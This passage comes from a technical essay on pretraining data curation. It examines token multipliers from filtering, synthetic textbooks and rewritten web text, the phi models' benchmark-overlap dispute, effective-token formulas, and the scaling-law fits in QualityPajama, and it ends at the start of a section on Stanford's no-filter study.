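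Most of the saving disappears once we include the filter. In the units of the paper, a full training run costs 24 accelerator-hours, and scoring C4 costs 10. With 44% less training, the total is 23.4 hours, a saving of about 2%. The scores can serve for later runs, so the result depends on how many runs share the cost:

net multiplier = T / (T/M + S/k)

T is the compute used by a baseline run, M is the multiplier before counting the filter's compute, S is the filter's compute, and k is the number of runs that share the filter. For this filter, the net multiplier is 1.02 with one run and about 1.7 with ten.

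The same formula applies to DataRater, where training the scorer took 58.4% as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model. The best result on the Pile then gives a net multiplier of 0.89, a loss, if the scorer is used for one training run, and 1.2 if it is used for two. Calian and colleagues argue that developers would spread this compute over many models, some of them much larger. That is reasonable if the saving lasts at larger sizes, which they did not test.

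### What a multiplier has to state

Readers can interpret a multiplier only if they know the baseline pool, the metric, the model size, the token budget and the compute used to build and run the filter. The description of the pool should include any earlier cleaning and whether the curated data came from that pool. The description of the metric should include the prompt format, and the token budget should include any repetition. The table gives these details for five of the figures above.

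| Multiplier | Baseline pool | Metric | Model size | Baseline tokens | Cost of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRater, 1.9 (compute) | The Pile | HellaSwag | 1 billion | 25 billion | Scoring included, training the scorer excluded |
| DataRater, 1.07 (compute) | C4 | Held-out loss | 1 billion | 25 billion | Scoring included, training the scorer excluded |
| DatologyAI, 7.7 | RedPajama v1, without duplicates | 15 benchmarks, five examples | 2.7 billion | 180 billion | Not stated |
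| DatologyAI, 3.4 | DCLM-Baseline, a different source | 15 benchmarks, five examples | 2.7 billion | 180 billion | Not stated |
| Sachdeva and colleagues, 1.8 | C4 | Perplexity on high-quality text | 800 million | 524 billion, almost three passes | Excluded; 1.02 if one run pays for scoring |

No two of the three methods were tested with the same pool, metric and model size, so the first column can't be used to rank them. DatologyAI's 7.7 may be higher than DataRater's 1.07 because its method is better or because its baseline was easier to beat. Finding out would require testing both methods on the same pool.

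## Textbook-style and rewritten text

Filtering selects from existing pages. Developers can also have a language model produce training text, either by writing textbook-style lessons from scratch or by rewriting web pages. Microsoft's phi models made the textbook approach well known in 2023, but the published comparisons don't yield a token multiplier. Later experiments with rewritten pages do, and they also suggest where the gain comes from.

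### The phi models

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of the models, phi-1, which writes short Python functions. The researchers had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 code files for their educational value to a beginner. They trained a classifier on the grades and used it to cut 35 billion tokens of public code to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks. The researchers trained phi-1 on the filtered code and textbooks for about eight passes, then fine-tuned it on 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. StarCoder, an open model with 12 times as many parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a special prompt.

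Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics, generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on them, and added phi-1's training text. They report that the resulting model, phi-1.5, performs comparably to models five times larger. Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* (December 2023) reports that its successor "matches or outperforms models up to 25x larger" on complex benchmarks.

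| Model | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Training tokens | Synthetic share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1, before fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 51 billion | about a seventh |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | 150 billion | a little over 80% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | not stated | 1.4 trillion | not stated |

The 25 is a ratio of parameters, not tokens, and the larger model is Meta's Llama-2-70B. In Microsoft Research's own table, Phi-2 leads this model on coding by 53.7 to 38.3 but trails it on maths by 61.1 to 64.1 and on the other three groups of tests, although Microsoft Research says that Phi-2 outperforms it on both coding and maths. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) repeated the 25-times claim without "up to" or the restriction to complex benchmarks.

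### Why the phi results give no multiplier

The phi comparisons can't isolate the effect of the text because the models come from different developers and differ in size, training recipe and mix of code and prose. Microsoft also transferred what phi-1.5 had learned into phi-2, which gave phi-2 an advantage unrelated to its text.

Comparing phi-1.5 with Llama-7B, an earlier Meta model, shows the problem. phi-1.5 has about a fifth as many parameters, trained on about a seventh as many tokens, and used about a thirtieth as much distinct text. It scored higher on ARC-Easy (75.6% against 68.2%) and lower on HellaSwag (47.6% against 56.2%). The ARC-Easy result could be used to claim a ratio of 5, 7 or 30, depending on whether one counts parameters, training tokens or distinct text, but the HellaSwag result supports none of these. The phi-1 paper has a similar ambiguity. It says that a Replit model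 needed 100 times more training tokens to reach about the same HumanEval score as phi-1 before fine-tuning. The Replit model's 525 billion tokens are 75 times phi-1's distinct text but ten times the tokens phi-1 processed.

An experiment in the phi-1 paper comes closer to a real multiplier. A model with 350 million parameters levelled off at 12.2% on HumanEval after about 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code. The same model reached 17.7% after about 75 billion tokens of filtered code, so the filter's multiplier at that score is more than about 2.7. Adding synthetic textbooks to the filtered code raised the score to 20.1%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the three scores correspond to 20, 29 and 33 solved problems, and adding the textbooks gained four.

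Alongside phi-1.5, Microsoft trained two more models of the same size and design, one on filtered web text and code only, and one on a mix that was about 40% new synthetic text. The model trained on the mix scored higher on ARC-Easy (76.1% against 66.6%), WinoGrande (74.0% against 60.4%) and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems (44.6% against less than 3%). The two were nearly equal on HellaSwag. This is much better evidence that the synthetic text helped, but we can't convert the gap into tokens because the report gives only final scores and doesn't say how long the web-only model trained.

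### The dispute over benchmark overlap

phi-1's exercises have the same form as HumanEval problems, in which the model completes a function from a description. Fine-tuning on them raised phi-1's score from 29% to 51%, by far the largest single gain in the paper, and naturally raised the suspicion that GPT-3.5 had written out versions of the test.

Gunasekar and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words shared by phi-1's training exercises and the HumanEval test, and found only false matches. This check is weak because a model can reword a test question. LMSYS (2023), a research group that evaluates language models, found reworded HumanEval-style problems in another GPT-generated dataset. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore also compared the structure and meaning of the code. At their strictest threshold, 71 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. phi-1 solved 82%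 of those and 27% of the rest. When they deleted the matching exercises and retrained the model, it still scored 50.6%. After they deleted 40% of all the exercises, it scored 45.1%, compared with StarCoder's 41.5%.

So phi-1 had not simply memorised answers. But on the problems with no close match, it did no better than StarCoder at any threshold, except for one near-tie. Its lead came from problems similar to the exercises. The researchers also commissioned 50 unusual new problems and had GPT-4 grade the answers. They describe phi-1's score of 52% as "significantly higher than StarCoder", which scored 51%.

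The argument became public with phi-1.5. Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, posted examples in which the model solved maths problems laid out exactly as in a benchmark but failed when the layout changed slightly. She took this as a sign of memorisation and called on Microsoft to release the training data. Pratyush Maini noted in a blog post that Microsoft's researchers had responded, and he declined to take sides. He was more worried that nobody outside Microsoft knew how the researchers had chosen the topics. A model can score much higher on a test after training on lessons about the subjects it covers, even if it has not seen the test questions.

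In the Phi-2 announcement, Microsoft Research conceded that many public benchmarks might leak into training data. It pointed to the phi-1 checks and said that Phi-2 had also beaten Mistral-7B and the Llama-2 models, on average, in internal tests. Those tests are private, so outsiders can't check them.

In an outside test, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Phi and Mistral models showed some of the largest drops in accuracy, of almost 10%. These drops support the suspicion of overfitting, but they are far too small to explain all of Phi-2's lead over Llama-2-7B in maths (61.1 to 16.5).

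### Rewriting the web

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, tried to keep the benefits of generated text without having anyone pick the topics. They split C4 into passages of at most 300 tokens and had Mistral-7B paraphrase them in four styles: language a toddler would understand, Wikipedia-like English, terse and abstruse prose, and questions and answers. They then trained models with 128 million to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts original and rewritten text.

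They report a speed-up of about 3, and a much higher one on the Pile, where a model trained on the mixture had lower average perplexity after 10 billion tokens than a model trained on C4 had after 150 billion. But a lot of the Pile looks nothing like C4, and the advantage was greatest on text such as scientific papers and posts from a programmers' forum. On held-out text from C4 itself, the mixture did slightly worse, so the multiplier there was below 1.

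The benchmark results can't show which figure is right. The 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.4% on eight general tests when trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 plus the rewrites. Without the rewrites, models scored 47.4% with the same amount of C4 and 47.3% with 170 billion tokens. Because the extra C4 didn't raise the score, these results can't be used to estimate how much more of it a model would need to match the one trained with rewrites.

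*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, where Maini by then led the research, used larger models and gives a clearer multiplier. It mixed 40% rewritten text with 60% randomly chosen RedPajama text. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters were trained on 180 billion tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters on a trillion. The table shows average accuracy on 14 benchmarks. Nemotron-Synth is the part of Nemotron-CC rewritten from its best pages. Cosmopedia is an open collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories. The question-and-answer row applies Maini's earlier method to RedPajama.

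| 40% synthetic text from | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all RedPajama) | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Question-and-answer rewriting | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-Synth | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model reached RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens and Nemotron-Synth's after 66.2 billion, which gives token multipliers of 7.7 and 2.7. The first happens to equal the figure DatologyAI published in 2024 for a different pipeline and a smaller model. As with the company's earlier results, the choice of baseline changes the multiplier almost threefold. ARC-Challenge also gained much more than HellaSwag, as it did with the classifiers, rising from 35.0 to 51.8 while HellaSwag rose from 65.7 to 69.1.

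Two features of the comparison favour BeyondWeb. DatologyAI rewrote pages it had selected from DCLM with its own filters, so the multiplier reflects both selection and rewriting. Cosmopedia contains only 27 billion tokens, so the 1-billion-parameter run had to repeat it about 15 times. These are again the company's own measurements.

### How much rewritten text to use

BeyondWeb fixed the share of synthetic text at 40%. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues varied it in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their baseline was unfiltered Common Crawl text. Mistral-7B rewrote some of it in a polished style or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters on subjects taken from the crawl. The researchers measured loss on 14 kinds of text from the Pile and on Wikipedia articles.

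Models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds Common Crawl reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on Common Crawl alone "at larger data budgets". Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on Common Crawl. Training only on textbooks was clearly worse, and a mix with two-thirds textbooks was also worse than Common Crawl alone. A mix with one-third textbooks was worse than Common Crawl in short runs but better after about 20 billion tokens.

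Mixing in two-thirds unfiltered web text helps a surprising amount. Kang and colleagues found that each dataset lacked some tokens that were common in the test text, even double line breaks, and a mixture has fewer such gaps. That can't be the whole explanation, because Common Crawl on its own matched the test text's word frequencies most closely and still did worse than the mixtures.

The best share also depended on style and scale:

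- For polished rewriting, it was about 30% throughout.
- For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones.
- For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and grew with scale.

The 30% figure is approximate, because the search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The main experiments tested 33%, though, and support a value near 30%.

The fitted curves suggest that no single multiplier describes these mixtures. Kang and colleagues estimate that the scaling law's loss floor, E, is lower for every mixture than for Common Crawl alone. If that's right, the multiplier keeps growing as the run gets longer, and the 5 to 10 applies only to some range of budgets. But a larger model seemed to benefit less from a high synthetic share than a longer run did. Their fits predicted loss at 200 billion tokens to within about 0.4%, but they extended the curves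 to 8 trillion, so the usual doubts about extrapolation apply.

This result probably differs from that of phi-1.5, which did well on mostly synthetic text, because the models were tested differently. Kang and colleagues measured only loss, while Microsoft reported benchmark scores. Maini and colleagues measured both. Their model trained only on question-and-answer rewrites matched the one trained on the mixture on general benchmarks, at 49.4%, even though leaving out the original text made perplexity much worse in many parts of the Pile.

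### Form, topics and borrowed knowledge

Generated text could be better than web text because its form is cleaner or closer to the test, because it covers a more useful mix of subjects, or because the generating model adds knowledge. The phi results can't separate these explanations, since Microsoft changed all three at once. Experiments that rewrite a fixed set of pages keep the subjects roughly the same, leaving form and added knowledge as the main possible explanations.

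The table lists some of these experiments. The scores are comparable only within a row, because the tests and models differ.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondWeb: rewrite ordinary pages | Source pages | Form, and anything the rewriter adds | 45.6 to 48.6 |
| Maini and colleagues: questions and answers instead of Wikipedia style | Source pages and rewriter | Form | 46.7 to 48.4 |
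| BeyondWeb: raise the share of conversational web pages from 4% to 50% | No generated text | Mix of pages | 43.2 to 44.1 |
| BeyondWeb: rewriter with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion | Source pages | Rewriter | 47.3 to 49.2 |

The form of the text seems to matter most. In *BeyondWeb*, rewriting ordinary pages gained 3.0 points, while starting from better pages added only another 0.6 and DatologyAI's undisclosed extras added 1.2 more. Cleaner text explains only part of the gain from rewriting, because Wikipedia-style prose is at least as clean as questions and answers, yet models trained on it scored lower on a set of mostly question-and-answer tests. Some of the gain therefore comes from matching the benchmark's format, just as some of the gain from filters comes from matching its subject.

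The mix of data matters too, though the conversational experiment found only a modest effect and tested types of page, not topics. The phi-1 exercises are better evidence about topics. All of phi-1's lead over StarCoder on HumanEval was on the types of problem its exercises covered, even after the researchers removed the closest matches.

The effect of knowledge added by the rewriting model is the hardest to isolate. It is probably not the main cause, because beyond a modest size, better-informed rewriters mostly don't produce better training text. In BeyondWeb's tests, increasing the rewriter's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters gained only 0.4 points. Among four rewriters with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best text. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama rewriter was no better than the 8-billion one,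 and was consistently worse for polished rewriting.

DatologyAI also compared Cosmopedia, which draws on a large model's knowledge and a chosen list of subjects, with a smaller model's simple summaries of web pages. Cosmopedia scored 47.1, the summaries 46.7, and the same pages repeated twice 45.5. Summarizing web pages apparently provided most of the benefit of generating textbooks.

Still, the effect isn't zero. The biggest gain from Maini and colleagues' rewriting was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. That score rose from 34.1% to 40.6%, about 40% of the total gain on the eight general tests. The researchers suggest that Mistral may have corrected misconceptions as it rewrote. They had checked that rewritten passages stayed close in meaning to the originals, but changing "can" to "cannot" would barely affect the result of that check. A clean test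 would need a rewriter trained only on the pages it was rewriting, and all the rewriters in these experiments had been trained on far more text.

### Counting generated tokens

The break-even rule for filters doesn't carry over to rewritten text, because rewriting keeps the original pages and adds to them. If a developer starts with D tokens and produces g new ones for each original, and m is the token multiplier for the mixture, then

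value of the stock = (1 + g) m D

and the break-even multiplier is 1/(1 + g). With one rewritten token for each original, as in Maini and colleagues' mixture, it's 0.5. The mixture could be only half as useful per token as ordinary web text and the stock would still be worth as much as before.

The multipliers don't show that a very large g would solve the shortage of text. They come from mixtures with plenty of original text, and tokens in a tenth paraphrase of the same page are presumably closer in value to repeated tokens than to fresh ones. At the 30% share that Kang and colleagues favour, g is only about 0.4. Forecasting when public text will run out would require knowing how quickly the value of further rewrites falls, which *BeyondWeb* lists as an open question.

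Training on a text and one paraphrase of it is clearly better than training on the same text twice, at least at small scale. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens built from 10 billion tokens of good web text. Repeating the text gave a benchmark score of 45.5%, and replacing the second copy with a rewritten version gave 49.2%. In a companion experiment, 20 billion distinct web tokens gave 46.2%, so on these benchmarks 10 billion tokens and their paraphrases were worth more than 20 billion distinct tokens. Some of the extra value may have come from the rewriting model's training data, which the token count leaves out.

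Generating text also takes much more compute than filtering it. Maini and colleagues needed about 25,000 GPU-hours to rewrite 85 billion tokens. They estimate that training one 1.3-billion-parameter model takes about 6,000 GPU-hours, though the speed they quote implies nearly 11,000. If the rewritten text made training three times faster, it would take four to seven such runs to save as much compute as the rewriting used. For a 13-billion-parameter model, which they estimate at 30,000 GPU-hours, the same speed-up would save 20,000, still less than the rewriting took. Their preliminary tests suggest that a smaller model could rewrite the text with about a third of the compute, which a single run of that size would more than save if the speed-up held.

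Newer rewriters that need less compute have strengthened the case for rewriting. *RePro* (2025) trained small models to rewrite web text and reports that they work up to 2.9 times faster than Maini and colleagues' method. It also made a comparison that most papers omit, giving a 1-billion-parameter baseline model extra training equal to the compute spent on rewriting. This allowed about four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens of a 72-billion-token pool. The model trained with rewritten text still scored higher in all five groups of tests, although its rewriter had only about a billion parameters.

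## Putting quality into the scaling-law formula

Training a model on every candidate dataset takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to put text quality into the scaling law. A formula that could turn a low-compute measurement of a dataset into a token multiplier would let developers compare datasets before training on them. Some researchers keep the standard formula and count good tokens more than once. Others fit the formula to each dataset separately and compare the constants.

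### Effective tokens

Chang and colleagues, at Meta, took the first approach. They replace the number of tokens D with a number of effective tokens:

D_q = D × exp(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

Diversity is the text's size after compression with gzip, divided by its original size. Gzip replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so repetitive text gets a low score. Syntheticity is one divided by the text's perplexity under Llama-2 7B chat. Text that a language model wrote tends to be easy for another model to predict, so it scores high.

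The researchers trained over 200 models, with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on three kinds of text. The first was a random sample of RefinedWeb. The second was pages selected for similarity to eight benchmarks of common sense and school science. The third included reasoning problems and textbook-style passages that Llama 3 70B had written from web pages. They then fitted the formula to average accuracy on the same eight benchmarks and got c₁ = −12.78 and c₂ = 0.64.

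The negative c₁ means that less diverse text counts for more. Suppose two datasets have the same syntheticity, but one has a diversity of 0.40 and the other 0.37. The ratio of their values per token is

exp(−12.78 × (0.37 − 0.40)) = exp(0.383) ≈ 1.47.

A token from the more repetitive dataset therefore counts as 1.47 tokens from the other, whatever the training length or model size.

The table applies the fitted constants to the full version of each dataset. Accuracy is the average over the seven model sizes.

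| Text | Distinct tokens | Diversity | Syntheticity | Value per token | Effective total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 11.0 billion | 0.364 | 0.026 | 1 | 11.0 billion | 41.6% |
| Selected pages | 7.1 billion | 0.291 | 0.040 | 2.6 | 18.2 billion | 43.8% |
| With generated text | 2.5 billion | 0.286 | 0.119 | 2.9 | 7.2 billion | 42.6% |

The formula correctly ranks the selected pages first, but it ranks the generated text below the random pages, even though models trained on the generated text were on average a point more accurate. Models with up to 350 million parameters did better with the generated text, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did three points worse. Chang and colleagues note that quality matters more in small models, but their formula can't account for this because its quality factor is the same for every model size.

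Diversity accounts for nearly all of the quality factor. Going from the highest diversity in the experiment to the lowest multiplies the value of a token by almost ten, while going from the lowest syntheticity to the highest adds only about 7%.

### Why repetition looks valuable

Taken literally, the formula implies that the best training text is one sentence repeated over and over. gzip would compress such a file to almost nothing, so the formula would count each of its tokens as about 110 tokens of ordinary web text with a diversity of 0.37. The syntheticity term would nearly double that number because the repeated text is so easy to predict. To be usable, the formula would need a level of diversity below which a token's value starts to fall.

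The odd sign probably arises because the less diverse datasets were also the ones designed for the tests. Chang and colleagues selected pages by their similarity to the eight benchmarks, and they prompted Llama 3 to write common-sense reasoning problems. Such targeting raises scores by itself, as Apple's results showed. With only three kinds of text, a fitted formula can't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of repetitive wording, so it attributes the whole gain to gzip.

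The random samples offer a cleaner test, since they come from one source and nobody targeted them at anything. Their measured diversity still ranges from 0.36, for the full sample of 11.0 billion tokens, to 0.46, for the sample of 9.9 billion. If the full sample contains the smaller one, these figures imply that it compresses to a smaller file than one of its own parts, so at least one measurement is probably wrong. Under the formula, a token in the full sample is still worth 3.6 times a token in the smaller one. With the other published constants, that difference should raise accuracy by about 1.3 points, but the two samples' accuracy, averaged over the seven model sizes, differed by less than 0.1 points.

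The models also trained on the same text many times. Each run lasted 100,000 steps and processed about 105 billion tokens, whatever the size of the dataset. That is 9.5 passes over the largest sample, about 42 over the full set with generated text, and more than 400 over the smallest version of that set. On the smallest version, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a training loss of 0.02, so it had practically memorised the text, but its loss on held-out text was 13.4. D in this formula is the number of distinct tokens, not the number processed, and the amount of training is fixed. The fitted constants therefore describe how well models learn from small datasets repeated many times, and there's no reason to expect the same constants for a single pass over fresh text.

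Chang and colleagues support the formula with a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and actual accuracy. They calculated it on the same runs they used to fit the seven constants, so it doesn't test prediction on a new dataset. Model size probably accounts for much of the correlation. On the full random sample, accuracy rose by ten points between the smallest model and the largest, while replacing random pages with selected ones added only two. A formula with no quality term might correlate almost as well, but they don't report that comparison.

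The appendix is less encouraging. It gives an R² of 0.45, meaning that the formula explains 45% of the variation in accuracy. In a fully converged fit of this kind, R² should equal the squared correlation, which is 0.69. Either the fitting stopped too early or the two figures come from different fits. The published results also contain errors. Two runs labelled as random text have exactly the same losses and accuracy as two runs with generated text.

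The authors acknowledge that they would need more, and more varied, data points to estimate the constants reliably. The idea of effective tokens is still reasonable, but the 1.47 in the worked example is too unreliable to use.

### Other ways to score text

Adding known amounts of noise to text defines quality more clearly than gzip does. Subramanyam and colleagues did this with text for translation and language models, and found that loss rose predictably as quality fell, while the amount of effective data fell less than proportionally to quality. Their score depends on knowing how much of the text they corrupted. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a web crawl, and some of the text in a crawl, such as advertisements, isn't a corrupted version of better text.

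gzip may still predict something useful about how a model should grow. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, trained models on artificial languages of varying complexity. As the text became harder to compress, the best use of a compute budget shifted towards more tokens and fewer parameters. This agrees in direction with a negative c₁, since text that teaches less per token calls for more tokens. But it's a result about invented grammars, in which the researcher controls the complexity and there is no spam.

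In *ScalingFilter*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) treat a page as higher quality if its loss falls more as model size increases. They warn that low perplexity alone favours simple and repetitive text, a criticism that also applies to syntheticity. They score each page by dividing its perplexity under a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by its perplexity under a 774-million-parameter one, so a higher score means the larger model gained more. They kept the highest-scoring 70% of web pages and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. It averaged 51.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.2% when they filtered by one model's perplexity and 48.2% with random pages.

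The argument for this method depends on an observation by Bi and colleagues about the scaling-law exponents. For compute-optimal training, the best model size grows as compute to the power

a = β / (α + β),

and Bi and colleagues found a higher a for better data. If that is a general rule, curation changes the exponents, and no rescaling of the token count can fully describe it.

### QualityPajama

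Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, ran the largest test of this idea in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They built 23 datasets from Common Crawl, together called QualityPajama. They made fourteen by filtering, which included removing offensive pages, pages with stray code or placeholder text, and duplicates, and sorting pages by sentence length and by PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to them. Mistral-7B rewrote web text for the other nine.

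The researchers trained over 2,000 models, more than 100 for each dataset, without repeating any data. The models for the filtered datasets had up to 8 billion parameters and trained on up to 40 billion tokens. For the rewritten datasets, the limits were 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. They measured loss on held-out Common Crawl text and on parts of the Pile, then fitted the standard scaling law to each dataset.

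All five constants changed with the data. Because the exponents α and β changed as well as the coefficients A and B, fitted curves for different datasets often cross, and the best dataset for a fixed amount of compute may not be the best for a fixed number of tokens. Ardalani and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole scaling curves instead of scores from one small experiment.

The changes don't follow the rule from Bi and colleagues. The exponent a was 0.48 for the text before the researchers removed offensive pages, and between 0.30 and 0.34 for the filtered versions they compared. So if filtering improved the text, the better data had a lower a. The two studies used different data and tests, so neither result refutes the other, but the exponent isn't yet a reliable measure of quality.

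Ardalani and colleagues also checked whether the distribution of word frequencies could predict the exponents, as some theories suggest. It had essentially no correlation with β (−0.005) and only a weak one with α (−0.37). Two of their datasets have almost identical frequency distributions, but one has a β of 0.24 and the other 0.18. A single easily computed statistic of the kind Chang and colleagues wanted would have to predict the exponents much better than word frequencies do.

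Some of the variation in the constants may come from the fitting. Across the filtered datasets, B and β had a rank correlation of 0.96, and A and α had one of 0.88. Ardalani and colleagues describe this as a tension, because a higher exponent lowers the loss and a higher coefficient raises it. But B and β are hard to estimate separately, so fits to noisy runs would show this correlation even if every dataset had the same true constants.

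The fits also differ from Apple's. At the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, the best ratio of tokens to parameters they predict is up to 182 times higher for one dataset than for another. Apple's researchers found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter whichever filter they used. The datasets differ, but Apple's ratio comes from compute budgets within the range of its runs, while a Llama-sized budget is about 20,000 times larger than that of any filtered run in QualityPajama.

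### A multiplier that depends on the constants

We can calculate what these fits imply for one curated token. Deduplication is the best case to use because the paper's largest claims are about it. Before deduplication, the fitted data term has B = 442.27 and β = 0.171, with a floor of E = 0.50. Removing exact duplicates changes the fit to B = 157.26, β = 0.156 and E = 0.05.

If we leave out the floor and the model-size term, equal loss requires

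442.27 / D₀^0.171 = 157.26 / D₁^0.156.

For D₁ = 100 billion deduplicated tokens, D₀ is about 4.6 trillion, so the token multiplier is 46. The multiplier falls to 31 for 10 trillion deduplicated tokens because deduplication lowered the exponent.

Including the floor reverses the trend. The equation becomes

0.50 + 442.27 / D₀^0.171 = 0.05 + 157.26 / D₁^0.156,

and the multiplier rises from 118 to 257. As the data terms shrink, the difference of 0.45 between the floors becomes a larger part of the total.

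The model-size term reverses it again. Deduplication increased this term, from 0.44 to 1.06 for a model with 8.1 billion parameters. The table compares these results with those for a mixture of one-third question-and-answer rewrites and two-thirds Common Crawl, measured against Common Crawl alone.

| Comparison | Terms included | 100 billion curated tokens | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deduplication | Data | 46 | 31 |
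| Exact deduplication | Data and floor | 118 | 257 |
| Exact deduplication | Data, floor and size (8.1 billion parameters) | 33 | 16 |
| One-third rewritten | Data | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| One-third rewritten | Data and floor | 3.3 | 5.1 |

The figures with the size term are rough, because the paper rounds α to two digits. Even so, the same two fits give multipliers from 16 to 257, with the advantage growing in some calculations and shrinking in others. The estimate for the rewritten mixture is much more stable. Its runs were up to five times longer, its floor is almost the same as Common Crawl's (1.41 against 1.42), and including the floor hardly changes the estimate.

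The deduplication multipliers are large partly because β is small. Halving B would have the same effect as multiplying the tokens by 58 with this exponent, and by 6.7 with the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues.

A more basic problem is that the printed constants can't describe real training runs. For 1 billion tokens before deduplication, the data term alone is 12.8. A model that gave equal probability to each of the about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of 11.8. By these constants, then, a model trained on a billion tokens does worse than one that has learned nothing. A billion tokens is well within the range of the experiment, so extrapolation doesn't explain the error.

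One explanation is that each printed constant may be an average over the different test sets, though the paper doesn't say which test text the constants refer to. B varies by orders of magnitude between tests, and the tests with a high B also tend to have a high β. An average B would mostly reflect those tests, and combining it with an average β would give a loss that is too high for any of them. Different averaging methods might also explain why the paper's exponents disagree. In an appendix, β rises from 0.195 to 0.209 after exact deduplication, instead of falling. With those exponents, the advantage of deduplicated text would grow with training even without a lower floor.

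### The hundredfold gain from deduplication

Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, made training 100 times more compute-efficient. They also report that their strictest setting, which removes pages about 70% similar to another page, needs 300 times less compute than no deduplication and 10 times less than exact deduplication. These ratios can't all hold at the same loss, since 100 times 10 is 1,000, not 300. They could hold at different losses, but then none of them is a general exchange rate.

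A gain of 100 is hard to reconcile with the amount of text removed. If the duplicates taught the model nothing, 83% of the original text would still be useful, and the multiplier would be about 1.2. For the multiplier to be much higher, the duplicates would have to do harm, or removing them would have to change the mix of subjects a great deal. Both are possible, because spam and standard legal notices recur more often than good articles. But for a gain of 100, including the duplicated 17% would have to waste 99% of the compute.

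We can check how far the claim depends on extrapolation. In compute-optimal training, the standard formula reduces to

L = E + K / C^γ, with γ = αβ / (α + β),

where C is the compute and K depends on A, B, α and β. The table uses the printed constants to compare text before and after exact deduplication.

| Compute used on deduplicated text | Compute multiplier | If both floors were equal |
|---|---|---|
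| 10^21 FLOPs | 13 | 6 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs (Llama 3.1 405B) | 35 | 2 |
| 10^27 FLOPs | 120 | 1.4 |

The largest filtered runs used at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. With these constants, the multiplier doesn't reach 100 until the budget is several hundred thousand times larger, and the baseline run needed to match it would be larger still. The paper plots its curves up to 10^35 FLOPs but doesn't say which point on them gives the figure of 100. At budgets larger than those of current models, almost all of the gain comes from the difference between the two floors.

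The floor, E, is also the constant that Ardalani and colleagues trust least. In an appendix, they refitted the formula to 299 combinations of training and test text, and 59% of the fits put E below 0.1. They treat such a low value as a failed fit, because no model can predict natural text almost perfectly. The floor of 0.05 after exact deduplication is below that threshold. Even when the training and test text came from the same source, the floor fell to zero unless the runs included models of at least 2 billion parameters and at least 5 billion tokens. In one example where the test text was mathematics, which was very different from the training text, the floor fell to zero however many runs they included.

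Ardalani and colleagues propose a remedy that pulls E towards a value estimated from the word frequencies of the training and test text. It reduced the share of collapsed floors from 59% to 3%. The exponents and coefficients still differed between datasets, and they conclude that the shifts "are not solely artifacts" of unstable fitting. This is fair support for the claim that curation changes more than B. It doesn't support the gains of 100 and 300, which come from the original method and weren't recalculated with the improved one. Even with the remedy, the median uncertainty in predicted loss is still 16%. If the same error applied to the part of the loss above the floor, it would change the compute multiplier by a factor of about 3.5.

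A gain this large would be visible without extrapolation. For a model of fixed size, a multiplier of 100 means that 400 million deduplicated tokens give the same loss as 40 billion ordinary ones, and both amounts are within the range that Ardalani and colleagues trained on. Comparing the measured losses of those runs would test the claim without any fitted constants.

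## Stanford's test of training with no filter

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers had more than enough filtered text to train their models without repeating any, so discarding nine pages out of ten did no harm. A developer who has trained on all the filtered text can either repeat it or add back the pages the filter removed. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford reported that, with enough compute, adding back every page gives the lowest loss. Whether this holds for a given training run depends on how quickly text loses its value with repetition.

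### What a repeated token is worth

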